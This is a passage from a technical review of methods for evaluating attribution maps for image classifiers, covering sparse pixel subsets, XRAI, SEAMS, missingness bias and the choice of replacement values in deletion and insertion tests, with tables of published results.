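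| Training images | Test images | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) | ResNet50, ImageNet (10% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Whole | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| Whole | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% | 55.7% |

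Four people classified CIFAR-10 images correctly 19.2% of the time when they saw only the selected 5% of pixels, and 68.2% of the time when they saw half the pixels. Guessing would give 10%.

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network confidently classifies an image based on patterns that mean nothing to people. They argue that these patterns are real regularities in the datasets, because classifiers trained only on the patterns also work on new images.

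The last row of the table weakens that argument for ImageNet. Inception v3 trained on random pixels came within 7 percentage points of its accuracy when trained on selected ones. When the true class only had to be among the top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better (85.4% against 83.7%). A retrained network can apparently learn to treat the scattered pixels as a low-resolution image, and almost any set of pixels works for this. The selection made a far larger difference with the original network, which scored 73.9% on selected pixels and 0.8% on random ones.

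The retrained networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on which network chose the pixels. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% on whole images, but it reached 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. ResNet18, which is normally more accurate, fell to 92.6% on pixels chosen by VGG16. A network is unlikely to recognize objects better with 95% of the picture missing. Pixels chosen to support one network's prediction probably reveal that prediction to the retrained network, partly through the pattern of missing pixels. If so, the high accuracy doesn't show that the pixels identify the object.

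### What sparse subsets say about a network

Without retraining, other networks classify the chosen pixels poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 and VGG16 reached 29.2% and 27.5%. If the pixels showed the features that identify a ship, a near-identical network should have been able to use them too.

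Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because every visible pixel is unaltered. But only 5% of the pixels are visible, and a uniform colour replaces the rest. There are more than 10^80 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search among them may find a pattern of dots on a plain background that happens to produce the right output. The researchers also trained networks on images with a random fifth of the pixels missing, and these networks needed larger subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupted spurious signals during training. The result also fits the simpler explanation that training on images with missing pixels makes networks harder to trigger with a few dots.

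The positions of the pixels can also mislead. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom of the CIFAR-10 images, mostly because of how the search broke ties. When the researchers broke ties at random, the cluster moved to the centre. The faster search produced subsets near the edges on the same dataset. It also selected many pixels near the edges of ImageNet images, often outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, for example, it kept parts of the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds. It may, but the search itself also seems somewhat biased towards edges.

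Studies disagree on whether a small subset suggests that an image has been misclassified. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite using their own search for minimal sufficient sets. They also found that the sizes and positions of the sets differed between architectures.

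A sparse subset can therefore be enough to preserve the prediction even if the network did not rely on it in the whole photograph. If a search finds 25 dots that preserve the prediction better than a map's highlighted region does, the map may still explain the original decision better.

### Intact regions and how XRAI grows them

The same definition works for regions. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the class score when the rest of the image is blurred, but would fall below 90% if any superpixel were removed. Newer methods also search for the best order of regions. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), they divide the image into superpixels, patches or object masks, and the usual tests are insertion and deletion.

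A connected region's effect can be fragile even when its texture is intact. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) looked for patches that a classifier recognizes although it fails on every crop two pixels smaller. The classifier's confidence dropped by 0.64 on average between such a patch and its best crop. This figure isn't typical, because the patches were chosen for being at the point where recognition fails.

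*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds regions out of pixel scores. It first computes integrated gradients with both a black and a white baseline, so that neither black nor white pixels automatically get a score of zero. It then cuts the image into segments six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include its edges. The segments overlap heavily, so the result depends less on any single segmentation.

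XRAI ranks segments by the order in which it adds them to an initially empty selection. At each step, it adds the segment with the highest average score among its pixels that aren't yet covered. Suppose a bird segment of 400 pixels has an average score of 0.2 and contains a head segment of 100 pixels averaging 0.5. XRAI adds the head first. The other 300 pixels of the bird average only 0.1, so XRAI would add a flower segment averaging 0.15 before them. The reported results use a variant that averages over the segment and the existing selection together.

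Grouping pixels is meant to make the scores more reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels that output 1 only when both have the value 127. Both pixels matter equally to that output, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, depending on how the function behaved far from those values. The two scores still added up to the right total, so a region containing both pixels would have received the right score.

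### Scoring preserved regions by file size

Kapishnikov and colleagues devised Performance Information Curves to test XRAI. They blur the whole image, restore the areas a map ranks highest, and record how the model's output changes as more of the image becomes sharp. One version of the curve plots accuracy, and the other plots the class probability as a share of its value on the original image.

The horizontal axis is unusual. Instead of the area restored, it shows the size of the partly sharp image as a compressed file, divided by the file size of the original. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that counting area is unfair to connected regions, because the same number of pixels can convey more when they trace the outline of a cat than when they fill a patch of its fur. These are the areas under the curves, where higher is better:

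| Map | Probability, ResNet50 | Probability, Inception | Accuracy, ResNet50 | Accuracy, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.634 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than XRAI on one of the four measures and was nearly level on two more, although the paper concludes that XRAI beats all the other methods. The comparison with integrated gradients is more informative because XRAI uses the same pixel scores. Grouping those scores into segments raised the ResNet50 probability result from 0.575 to 0.749.

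At least three things could explain that gain. Averaging removes noise from the scores, intact patches give the network complete textures, and the file-size axis favours regions. Sharp pixels scattered over a smooth blur are hard to compress, so a grainy map increases file size quickly. The argument about outlines and fur is good, but file size measures how hard an image is to compress, which isn't the same as how useful it is to a classifier. Plotting the results against both area and file size would show how much of the gain depends on the axis. The random row doesn't resolve this, because it has no counterpart made of random regions.

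### Region insertion

Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (later retitled *Attribution Equilibrium*), prefer insertion because deleting scattered pixels can change a network's prediction. From a photograph of a guenon monkey that VGG-16 classifies correctly, they erased the 4,000 pixels, about 8% of the image, that each of several attribution maps ranked highest. Two maps concentrated on the monkey's face, and erasing their top pixels left the prediction unchanged. Erasing LRP's more scattered pixels or a random set changed it to "stingray" or "shower cap", so a deletion test would rank the random set above the two maps of the face.

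Their alternative, "region insertion", places a map's highest-scoring pixels on a blurred blank image, from 1% to 20% of the pixels in steps of 1%, and measures the classifier's accuracy. Despite its name, the test inserts single pixels in order of score, and they form a region only if the map puts its high scores close together.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, accuracy rose faster with the tightly clustered maps from Nam and Lee's own method than with the other maps they tested. The method may find better evidence, but a test that gives the network patches for clustered maps and dots for scattered ones would favour clustered maps anyway.

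### SEAMS and fixed pixel budgets

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present SEAMS, a method that searches for a small mask sufficient to preserve a network's output. SEAMS replaces everything outside the mask with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. It then adjusts the mask to minimize the change in output, while penalizing the mask's size. The masks tend to form compact patches, although the method doesn't require them to be connected.

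Masks covering about 1.7% of the image kept the probability of the predicted class at 0.93 on average across ten photographs, with the rest of each image blurred. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blur with grey, the average fell to 0.68, and the probability for one photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, fell from 1.00 to 0.26. The mask was sufficient only together with the rough layout still visible in the blur.

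To compare with other methods, they kept the top 10% or 20% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. They also ran the deletion test, filling in the deleted pixels the same way. The table shows results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. DAVE and LeGrad are attribution methods suited to transformers, and iGOS++ is another method that searches for a mask.

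| Map | Class probability, 10% kept | Class probability, 20% kept | Deletion, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 80.2% | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 70.7% | 64.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% | 75.3% | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 67.5% | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 53.4% | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7% | 47.7% | 44.4 |

SEAMS leads by 17.8 points when 10% of the image is kept and by 4.9 points when 20% is kept. On a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, it scored 76.3% and 83.2% in the same two settings. LeGrad ranks near the bottom for preservation but is best at deletion. SEAMS does less well at deletion partly by design, because in an image of a basket of strawberries it marks only one or a few, and deleting those leaves the others visible.

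A further experiment, on 100 images and two smaller networks, included the two most relevant controls. One keeps randomly scattered pixels, and the other keeps a box in the centre of the image. The table gives the class probability with 10% of the pixels kept.

| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for the same network | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| SEAMS mask made for the other network | 60.3% | 53.6% |
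| Integrated gradients for the same network | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| Random scatter | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Centre box | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Randomly chosen pixels carry no information about what the network uses, yet on ViT-S/16 they scored far higher than integrated gradients and came within 8 points of SEAMS. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that ROAD can rebuild the image from an even sample of its pixels but not from a single box, because most of the missing pixels then have no original pixels near them. This may also be why extremal perturbations, which select one smooth area, scored so poorly.

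Random pixels did far worse when the rest of the image was filled with a uniform average colour. Inception v3 was right less than 1% of the time when given a random 10% of the pixels. The networks and measures differ, but the gap is so large that the filling is probably the main reason. An ordinary network can hardly use scattered points on a uniform background, but interpolating between them restores a picture it can use.

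A SEAMS mask made for one network worked well on the other, unlike the sparse CIFAR-10 subsets, but any even scatter of pixels would have got much of the same score. The transferred masks scored 8.7 points above the random control on ViT-S/16 and 9.7 points above it on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Another drawback of fixed budgets is that they can keep more pixels than an explanation selects. If the explanation selects 2% of the pixels and the tester keeps 10%, most of the kept pixels are ones it was not designed to rank. With 10% of the pixels kept, cutting the SEAMS search from 500 steps to 50 raised its score from 73.1% to 79.6% on a set of 100 images. The shorter search leaves a less sparse mask, which ranks more of the kept pixels.

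### A two-by-two comparison

These experiments change several things at once, so they can't show whether a result comes from the explanation, the use of points or regions, or the choice to delete or preserve them. A cleaner experiment would test all four combinations of deleting or preserving points or regions and hold everything else fixed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Poolpol and colleagues ran half of this comparison on breast MRI, testing patches but not single pixels. They deleted and inserted patches with the same masking inside the network and ran a random control for both tests. The random order scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. The two scores should be nearly equal, because inserting patches in random order produces the same kinds of images as deleting them in random order. A large gap would have suggested that the filling differed between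 the tests.

Many papers use different fillings for deletion and insertion. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) uses zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses random colours for deletion and a black background for insertion. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports poor insertion results where deletion results were good, and the reverse. A reader has to rule out a change of filling before attributing such a disagreement to the explanation.

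The full experiment could run as follows:

1. Take one fine-grained attribution map. Grad-CAM won't do, because its top pixels already form a region.
2. For the points, select the highest-scoring pixels until they cover 10% of the image. For the regions, rank segments by their mean score and select from the top until they cover the same area.
3. Delete each selection, then keep only that selection, with the same filling every time.
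4. Repeat each test with copies of the selection shifted to random positions, which keep its shape and number of borders.
5. Report how far the map's result differs from the average of its shifted copies.

Suppose the network's probability on the intact photograph is 0.90. These invented results show why the fifth step matters:

| Test | Points from the map | Shifted points | Regions from the map | Shifted regions |
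|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Keep 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The regions do better than their random controls by 0.35 on deletion and 0.45 on preservation, while the points do better than theirs by only 0.05 and 0.02. Without the controls, the points seem to do better on deletion and the regions on preservation.

Even in this design, the points and regions may lie in different parts of the picture, so a tester who cares only about shape should choose both from within one outline. Deletion and preservation also remove different amounts of the picture, since deleting a selected 10% removes only that 10%, while preserving it removes the other 90%. Comparing points with regions within one test is therefore safer than comparing deletion with preservation, unless the selection covers half the image.

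### Reading the results

The interpretations below are inferred from how the tests work and have not yet been checked by experiment. "Passing" a test means clearly beating the matched control.

| What passes | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests | The map finds evidence that the network needs and can manage with, at both scales | The map marks the centre or the outlines of objects, whatever the network uses |
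| Only deleting points | The map finds pixels to which the network is sensitive | The replaced pixels act as an adversarial example |
| Only keeping points | These pixels are enough for this network with this filling | The points sample the whole object, while a region of equal area covers only part of it |
| Both region tests, neither point test | The map finds the right places but not the right pixels within them | Single pixels can't carry the texture the network needs, however well the map ranks them |
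| Only keeping regions | The region is enough, and so is something outside it | The filling leaves traces of the deleted region, as a weak blur would |
| Only deleting regions | The network needs the region together with its surroundings | With 90% of the image replaced, no selection of this size could work |

Some of these other possible reasons for the results are easy to test. If the explanation passes all four tests, the tester can run a centred blob and an edge map through the same tests. If they pass by as much as the explanation does, the tester learns little about the network from the result.

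When only the kept points pass, it is useful to test them on a second network trained on the same data. The sparse CIFAR-10 subsets would fail this test. If the points pass on both networks, they probably carry evidence that is in the picture, though perhaps only because they trace the object's overall shape. Keeping random pixels from inside the object's outline would show whether the exact choice of points matters.

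If only the region tests pass, the tester can keep the top pixels in small blocks, such as 3 by 3, without changing the total area. A sharp improvement would suggest that the network needed local texture and that single pixels were too small a unit for judging the map. If the blocks do no better than single pixels, the map's fine detail is more likely to be noise. Either explanation could apply to integrated gradients and XRAI, because the published comparison can't distinguish between them.

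When a region passes the preservation test but fails the deletion test, the tester can use the backward search of Carter and colleagues to look directly for redundancy. The tester masks the region and searches the remaining segments for another sufficient subset. If there is one, the region failed the deletion test because the image contained redundant evidence, such as a second dog or a second strawberry, and the map was incomplete but not wrong.

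The opposite result, where only the deleted regions pass, is a reason to check the raw class probabilities. If they are close to zero both for the map's region and for its shifted copies, the preservation test could not have shown a difference. Keeping 30% or 50% of the image may raise the probabilities enough to compare them. If the map's region still does no better than its copies, the network probably needs the region's surroundings.

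Sometimes a map fails all four tests. This doesn't prove that the map is uninformative, because even a perfect map would fail them on a picture with evidence everywhere, such as an aerial photograph of farmland.

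## What the removed inputs are replaced with

A tester can delete a pixel only by overwriting it, and the network then processes the new value as part of the picture. A network built for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels takes in exactly 150,528 numbers, so none can be left out. A convolutional filter also needs a value at every position, because it multiplies each value in a small window by a weight and adds up the results.

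Replacing a pixel with zero isn't neutral, because it can create an edge that wasn't in the image. Suppose a filter finds vertical edges by subtracting the left pixel from the right one. On an evenly lit wall where both pixels are 5, it outputs 0. If the tester sets the left pixel to 0, the filter outputs 5, as it would for a strong edge. Zero also doesn't always mean black, because many networks first subtract the average colour of their training images, which makes zero stand for that average and black a negative number.

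*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes two principled ways to choose the replacement values. A conditional replacement draws values that fit the visible pixels, so it would usually fill a hole above a beach with sky. A marginal replacement ignores the visible pixels and might put part of a kitchen there. With either method, the tester should ideally average the network's output over many draws, but most tests use only one.

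### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by the replaced areas rather than by the loss of what was there. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions of a ResNet-50 shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For example, it classified a flatworm with randomly placed black squares as a crossword puzzle, which the squares resemble. Predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least salient patches first.

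The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues deleted patches from the ResNet's images in four orders: one from a LIME explanation of that network, two from LIME explanations of other networks, and one random. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. The explanations may be partly to blame, because LIME also hides patches to compute its scores. When they varied the colour LIME used to hide patches, the resulting explanations agreed with one another little more than random ones would.

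Random deletion sometimes beats real attribution maps. One reason, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that the pattern of holes can add misleading information.

In medical images, the bias may favour one diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". After they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on masked and on intact images:

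bias = Σ_c P_masked(c) · log( P_masked(c) / P_intact(c) )

If a network predicts a tumour in half the intact scans but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. A bias of zero means the class frequencies haven't changed. Some change is legitimate, though, because hiding a tumour should make the network predict "healthy" more often. Errors can also go undetected if they cancel out, as when equal numbers of scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

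Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without changing the network. They take its raw class scores z and compute corrected scores Wz + b, choosing W and b so that masked images get the same labels as the originals. This often worked at least as well as retraining the network. The correction has only 12 adjustable numbers for three classes, but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where overfitting becomes a risk. Another concern for testers is that the correction aims to preserve the original label even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it.

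### What each replacement leaves behind and adds

Every common replacement either leaves some of the original information in place or adds something new, and most do both.

| Replacement | What remains of the removed part | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Its outline | Sharp edges and flat shapes |
| Blur | Its colours and rough layout | An out-of-focus area |
| Noise | Nothing but its outline, or almost everything if the noise is weak and added to the original values | Grain |
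| Content from another image | Its outline, where the two images don't match | Evidence for other classes |
| Inpainting from nearby pixels | Whatever the neighbours reveal about it | Smears in large holes |
| Diffusion model | Whatever the rest of the picture implies about it | Invented objects and textures |
| Leaving patches out of a transformer | The positions of the gaps | Fewer patches than the network usually receives |

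Constant colours are still in use. Trędowicz and colleagues filled deleted pixels with the mean colour in one of their tests of SEAMS. Choosing a different colour doesn't solve the problem, since Jain and colleagues got similar results with the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel.

Blur reduced the bias in their experiments but didn't eliminate it. They could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred photograph, so the network may be able to as well. The amount of blur matters, and *FRInGe* (2026) ties it to the size of the image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, its rule replaces each deleted pixel with the average of a 23-by-23 window. This removes the whiskers from a cat's face but leaves a patch of the cat's colour in the same place.

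Patches from other photographs look natural on their own but don't match the rest of the picture. Blücher and colleagues found that this mismatch sharply reduced the network's confidence in the original class.

Generative models fill removed regions without obvious seams, but the quality of the fills varies. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) used visual inspection to compare four models for editing photographs given to a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, SDXL was inconsistent, and Stable Diffusion was the most reliable. Blücher and colleagues object to judging fills by eye because an image that looks odd to a person may not be a problem for the network.

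Testers can avoid replacement values by using a vision transformer, which turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token and attaches the patch's position. The attention layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can drop some or stop the others from attending to them (attention masking). When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens, a small transformer usually kept its original prediction or gave another that suited the visible part of the image. Much of the benefit came from the architecture, since the transformer also handled black patches far better than the ResNet did.

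Attention masking only works on whole patches, so it can't be used to test individual points. If a tester picks 1% of the pixels at random, about 92% of the 16-by-16 patches will contain at least one of them. Jain and colleagues drop a patch if any part of it is to be removed, so deleting those pixels would delete nearly the whole image.

### Four replacements on the same breast scans

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three constant replacement values. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The network classified each sample as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven methods of making explanation maps, five of which can explain a chosen class.

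The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of those five. It omits the fifth, GMAR, because the paper gives two different scores for it under attention masking. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-SAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
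| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.377 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.417 |

The best maps scored about the same whatever the replacement, while the random order's score changed greatly.

With black patches, every score is close to one third, which is what the class-averaged score would be if the network gave the same three probabilities to every scan. The first few black patches may therefore have made the output nearly independent of the scan, so that later deletions had little effect.

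Poolpol and colleagues conclude that maps perform similarly to random masking when the replacement is a fixed intensity. This is true when the replacement is black, but not when it is each scan's own darkest value. With the darkest value, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.153, nearly as much as the 0.176 under attention masking. Convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so someone testing one on scans with a dark background could try using each scan's darkest value instead.

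The study also found that some maps have an advantage because they explain a particular class. Two of the seven methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, give the same map for every class. To compare the others with them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and gradient attention rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from explaining a particular class, though the switch to absolute gradients may also have hurt Grad-CAM.

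The network classified only 57% of the test cases correctly, and the study covers one network and one task. A map can faithfully explain a poor classifier, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the ranking of the methods may not hold for a stronger network.

### Reliability depends on the size of the unit

The random order's score also measures the replacement itself. Blücher and colleagues call a closely related quantity the R-OMS score, short for "reference out-of-model-scope". They replace random sets of superpixels and record the probability that the network then assigns to the class it predicted for the intact image. A high score means the network can still use the parts that remain.

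Suppose a network gives the original class a probability of 0.9 on the intact image. With mean colour, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the tester replaces 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the image. With a diffusion model, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Including the intact image, the averages are 0.28 and 0.52, so the diffusion model counts as more reliable. If the tester recorded only the network's highest probability, a replacement method would look reliable even when it made the network confidently report a crossword puzzle.

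Blücher and colleagues compared five replacements on ImageNet photographs: the mean colour, a colour sampled from the same image, content from a random training image, simple inpainting from nearby pixels, and a diffusion model. The size of the superpixels had opposite effects on two groups:

- The mean colour, the sampled colour and the content from another image were more reliable with large superpixels.
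- Simple inpainting and the diffusion model were more reliable with small ones.

The divisions ranged from 25 to 5,000 superpixels per image. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the average superpixel covers about 2,000 pixels at the coarsest division and 10 at the finest. With small superpixels, flat fills create more borders, but inpainting has original pixels close to every hole.

The replacement mattered more than the number of superpixels or the network, and the shape of the superpixels mattered least. The network still made a large difference. When Blücher and colleagues covered parts of images with the mean colour, one ResNet50 quickly lost confidence, while another often recognized heavily covered images, apparently because its more elaborate training had taught it to ignore flat patches. On a vision transformer, filling the removed regions with a diffusion model gave scores close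 to those from dropping tokens. They take this as evidence that diffusion is a natural replacement.

However, a high R-OMS score can also mean that the tester hasn't removed much. Leaving the image untouched would give the highest score. Segments that follow an object's outline raised the score of the flat fills, perhaps because the outline of the hole showed what had been there. The score alone can't distinguish a replacement that leaves the rest of the image usable from one that restores the deleted part.

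The choice of replacement matters when comparing points with regions. For example, a row of eight pixels has a bright spot in the middle, with values 10, 10, 50, 90, 90, 50, 10, 10. The tester deletes either two separate pixels, the third and fifth, or two adjacent ones, the fourth and fifth.

| Replacement | Two separate pixels deleted | Two adjacent pixels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10, 10, **0**, 90, **0**, 50, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 50, **0**, **0**, 50, 10, 10 |
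| Interpolation | 10, 10, **50**, 90, **70**, 50, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 50, **50**, **50**, 50, 10, 10 |

Replacing the deleted points with black makes two dark gaps when the points are separate and one when they are adjacent. Interpolation barely changes the row when the points are separate, but it removes the row's peak when they are adjacent. A test may therefore exaggerate the importance of scattered points if it uses black and understate it if it uses interpolation.

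The same replacement has different side effects on points and regions, so a comparison of the two should use at least one flat colour and one kind of inpainting. If regions beat their random controls by more than points do with both replacements, the replacement is less likely to explain the difference. Blücher and colleagues ranked explanation methods under 40 combinations of replacement, unit size and network, and the rankings often disagreed.

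### Removing information without making the image strange

*Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) requires a replacement to remove the information in the deleted area and to keep the image similar to those the network was trained on. The paper measures the first by how far the class scores shrink, and the second by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image.

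The main experiment used a ResNet50, 11 replacements and more than 15 attribution methods, with 14,000 explanations for the insertion test. The replacements included flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. None of them both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. The better a replacement removed information, the further it moved the image from that data. For some replacements, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image consisting only of the replacement.

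The ranking of methods by deletion changed greatly with the replacement, while the ranking by insertion was much more stable, though somewhat less so on a vision transformer. This stability could reflect how the network handles strange images rather than an advantage of insertion. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so it may give the best score to whichever map brings back a recognizable photograph soonest. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from the early steps, when the image was still fairly normal.

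The paper also argues that the best explanation depends on the replacement even for a linear network, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, and their weights are 2 and 1. The output is 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the second input should rank higher. Subtracting 0.5 from the first input lowers the output by 1, and subtracting 0.5 from the second lowers it by 0.5, so the order reverses. The best ranking follows x_i·w_i when inputs are set to zero and w_i when they are lowered by a fixed amount.

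The published proof for the second case has a sign error. It adds random noise between 0 and 1, which raises the inputs on average. With positive weights the output rises too, so deleting the inputs with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score instead of the best. The result holds if the noise lowers the inputs. The general conclusion is still correct, but it doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong. Setting an input to zero measures its whole contribution, while a small shift measures how sensitive the output is to it.

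*Back to the Baseline* proposes a different blank image for each network. An optimizer adjusts an image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. The resulting images vary widely between networks, and they balanced the two requirements better than the other replacements did. But the optimizer makes the image blank to the network only as a whole, and pieces of it are not guaranteed to remain neutral when a deletion test places them next to parts of a photograph.

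### When generated content brings the evidence back

Diffusion models produce the most natural-looking images, but they may restore the evidence that the tester deleted. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map marks the snow. When the tester deletes it, the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image still shows a husky in a partly snowy scene. The prediction stays the same, and the faithful map gets a bad score. If a map wrongly marks the dog, the diffusion model may replace the dog with snow and add to the evidence.

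The problem is worse for scattered points. In another example from the paper, one map selects pixels that look random, and another selects pixels in a more structured pattern. The diffusion model reconstructs the same image content from both, so their deletion scores are the same.

There is a good argument for conditional replacement. If the visible pixels make snow almost certain, the hidden snow adds little information, and the prediction shouldn't change much. On this view, the test correctly measures what the deleted pixels add to the rest of the picture. However, someone looking for a shortcut wants to know whether the network uses the snow at all. A replacement that breaks the link with the surroundings is better for that, even though it makes the image less natural.

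### Painting in a different class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deliberately use a generative model to add evidence for another class. If a network's first choice for a picture is "cat" and its second is "fox", their "stratified inpainting" test repaints the area that a map ranks highest with a fox. The test has five steps:

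1. Average the map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Select the top patches, from 10% to 50% of the image.
3. Have Stable Diffusion repaint them, with the name of the network's second choice as the prompt.
4. Give a score of zero unless the prediction changes to that class.
5. Otherwise, make a new map for the second class. The score is the share of its top pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already among the top pixels for that class.

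If 80 of 100 top pixels meet the condition in the last step, the score is 0.8. A change to "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count as a success, because the new class must be a particular one.

Stable Diffusion can't produce recognizable pictures of every ImageNet class, so Cohen and colleagues had it generate 20 pictures of each class and kept the classes for which the classifier recognized at least half of the pictures. This left 661 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for the transformer.

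One paper compared its test with older ones by rescaling each test's scores and measuring how far the average attribution method was from a random selection. A larger distance means the test separates the two more clearly.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
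| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On the vision transformer, blur and mean colour separated the maps from random selection about as well as stratified inpainting did.

For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, ranked first in the older tests. Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first under stratified inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because its scattered pixels disrupt the network. That fits the isolation effect, but the new test may be biased the other way. Stable Diffusion needs enough space to paint a fox and handles distant single pixels badly, so the test averages the map over patches. A compact map gives it one large area to repaint, while a scattered map or a random selection gives it many small ones. The wider separation from random selection may therefore come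 partly from the shape of the repainted region. Repainting a shifted copy of each map's region would help check this.

Success also doesn't show that the network used the repainted area in the original image. Painting a fox over empty lawn might change the prediction even if the lawn had no effect on it before. The last step is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but it relies on new maps from the method being tested.

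In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses comparing maps on which the new test and an older one disagreed. They strongly preferred the new test's choice. Cohen and colleagues take this as support for both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's preferences can only establish plausibility.

### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

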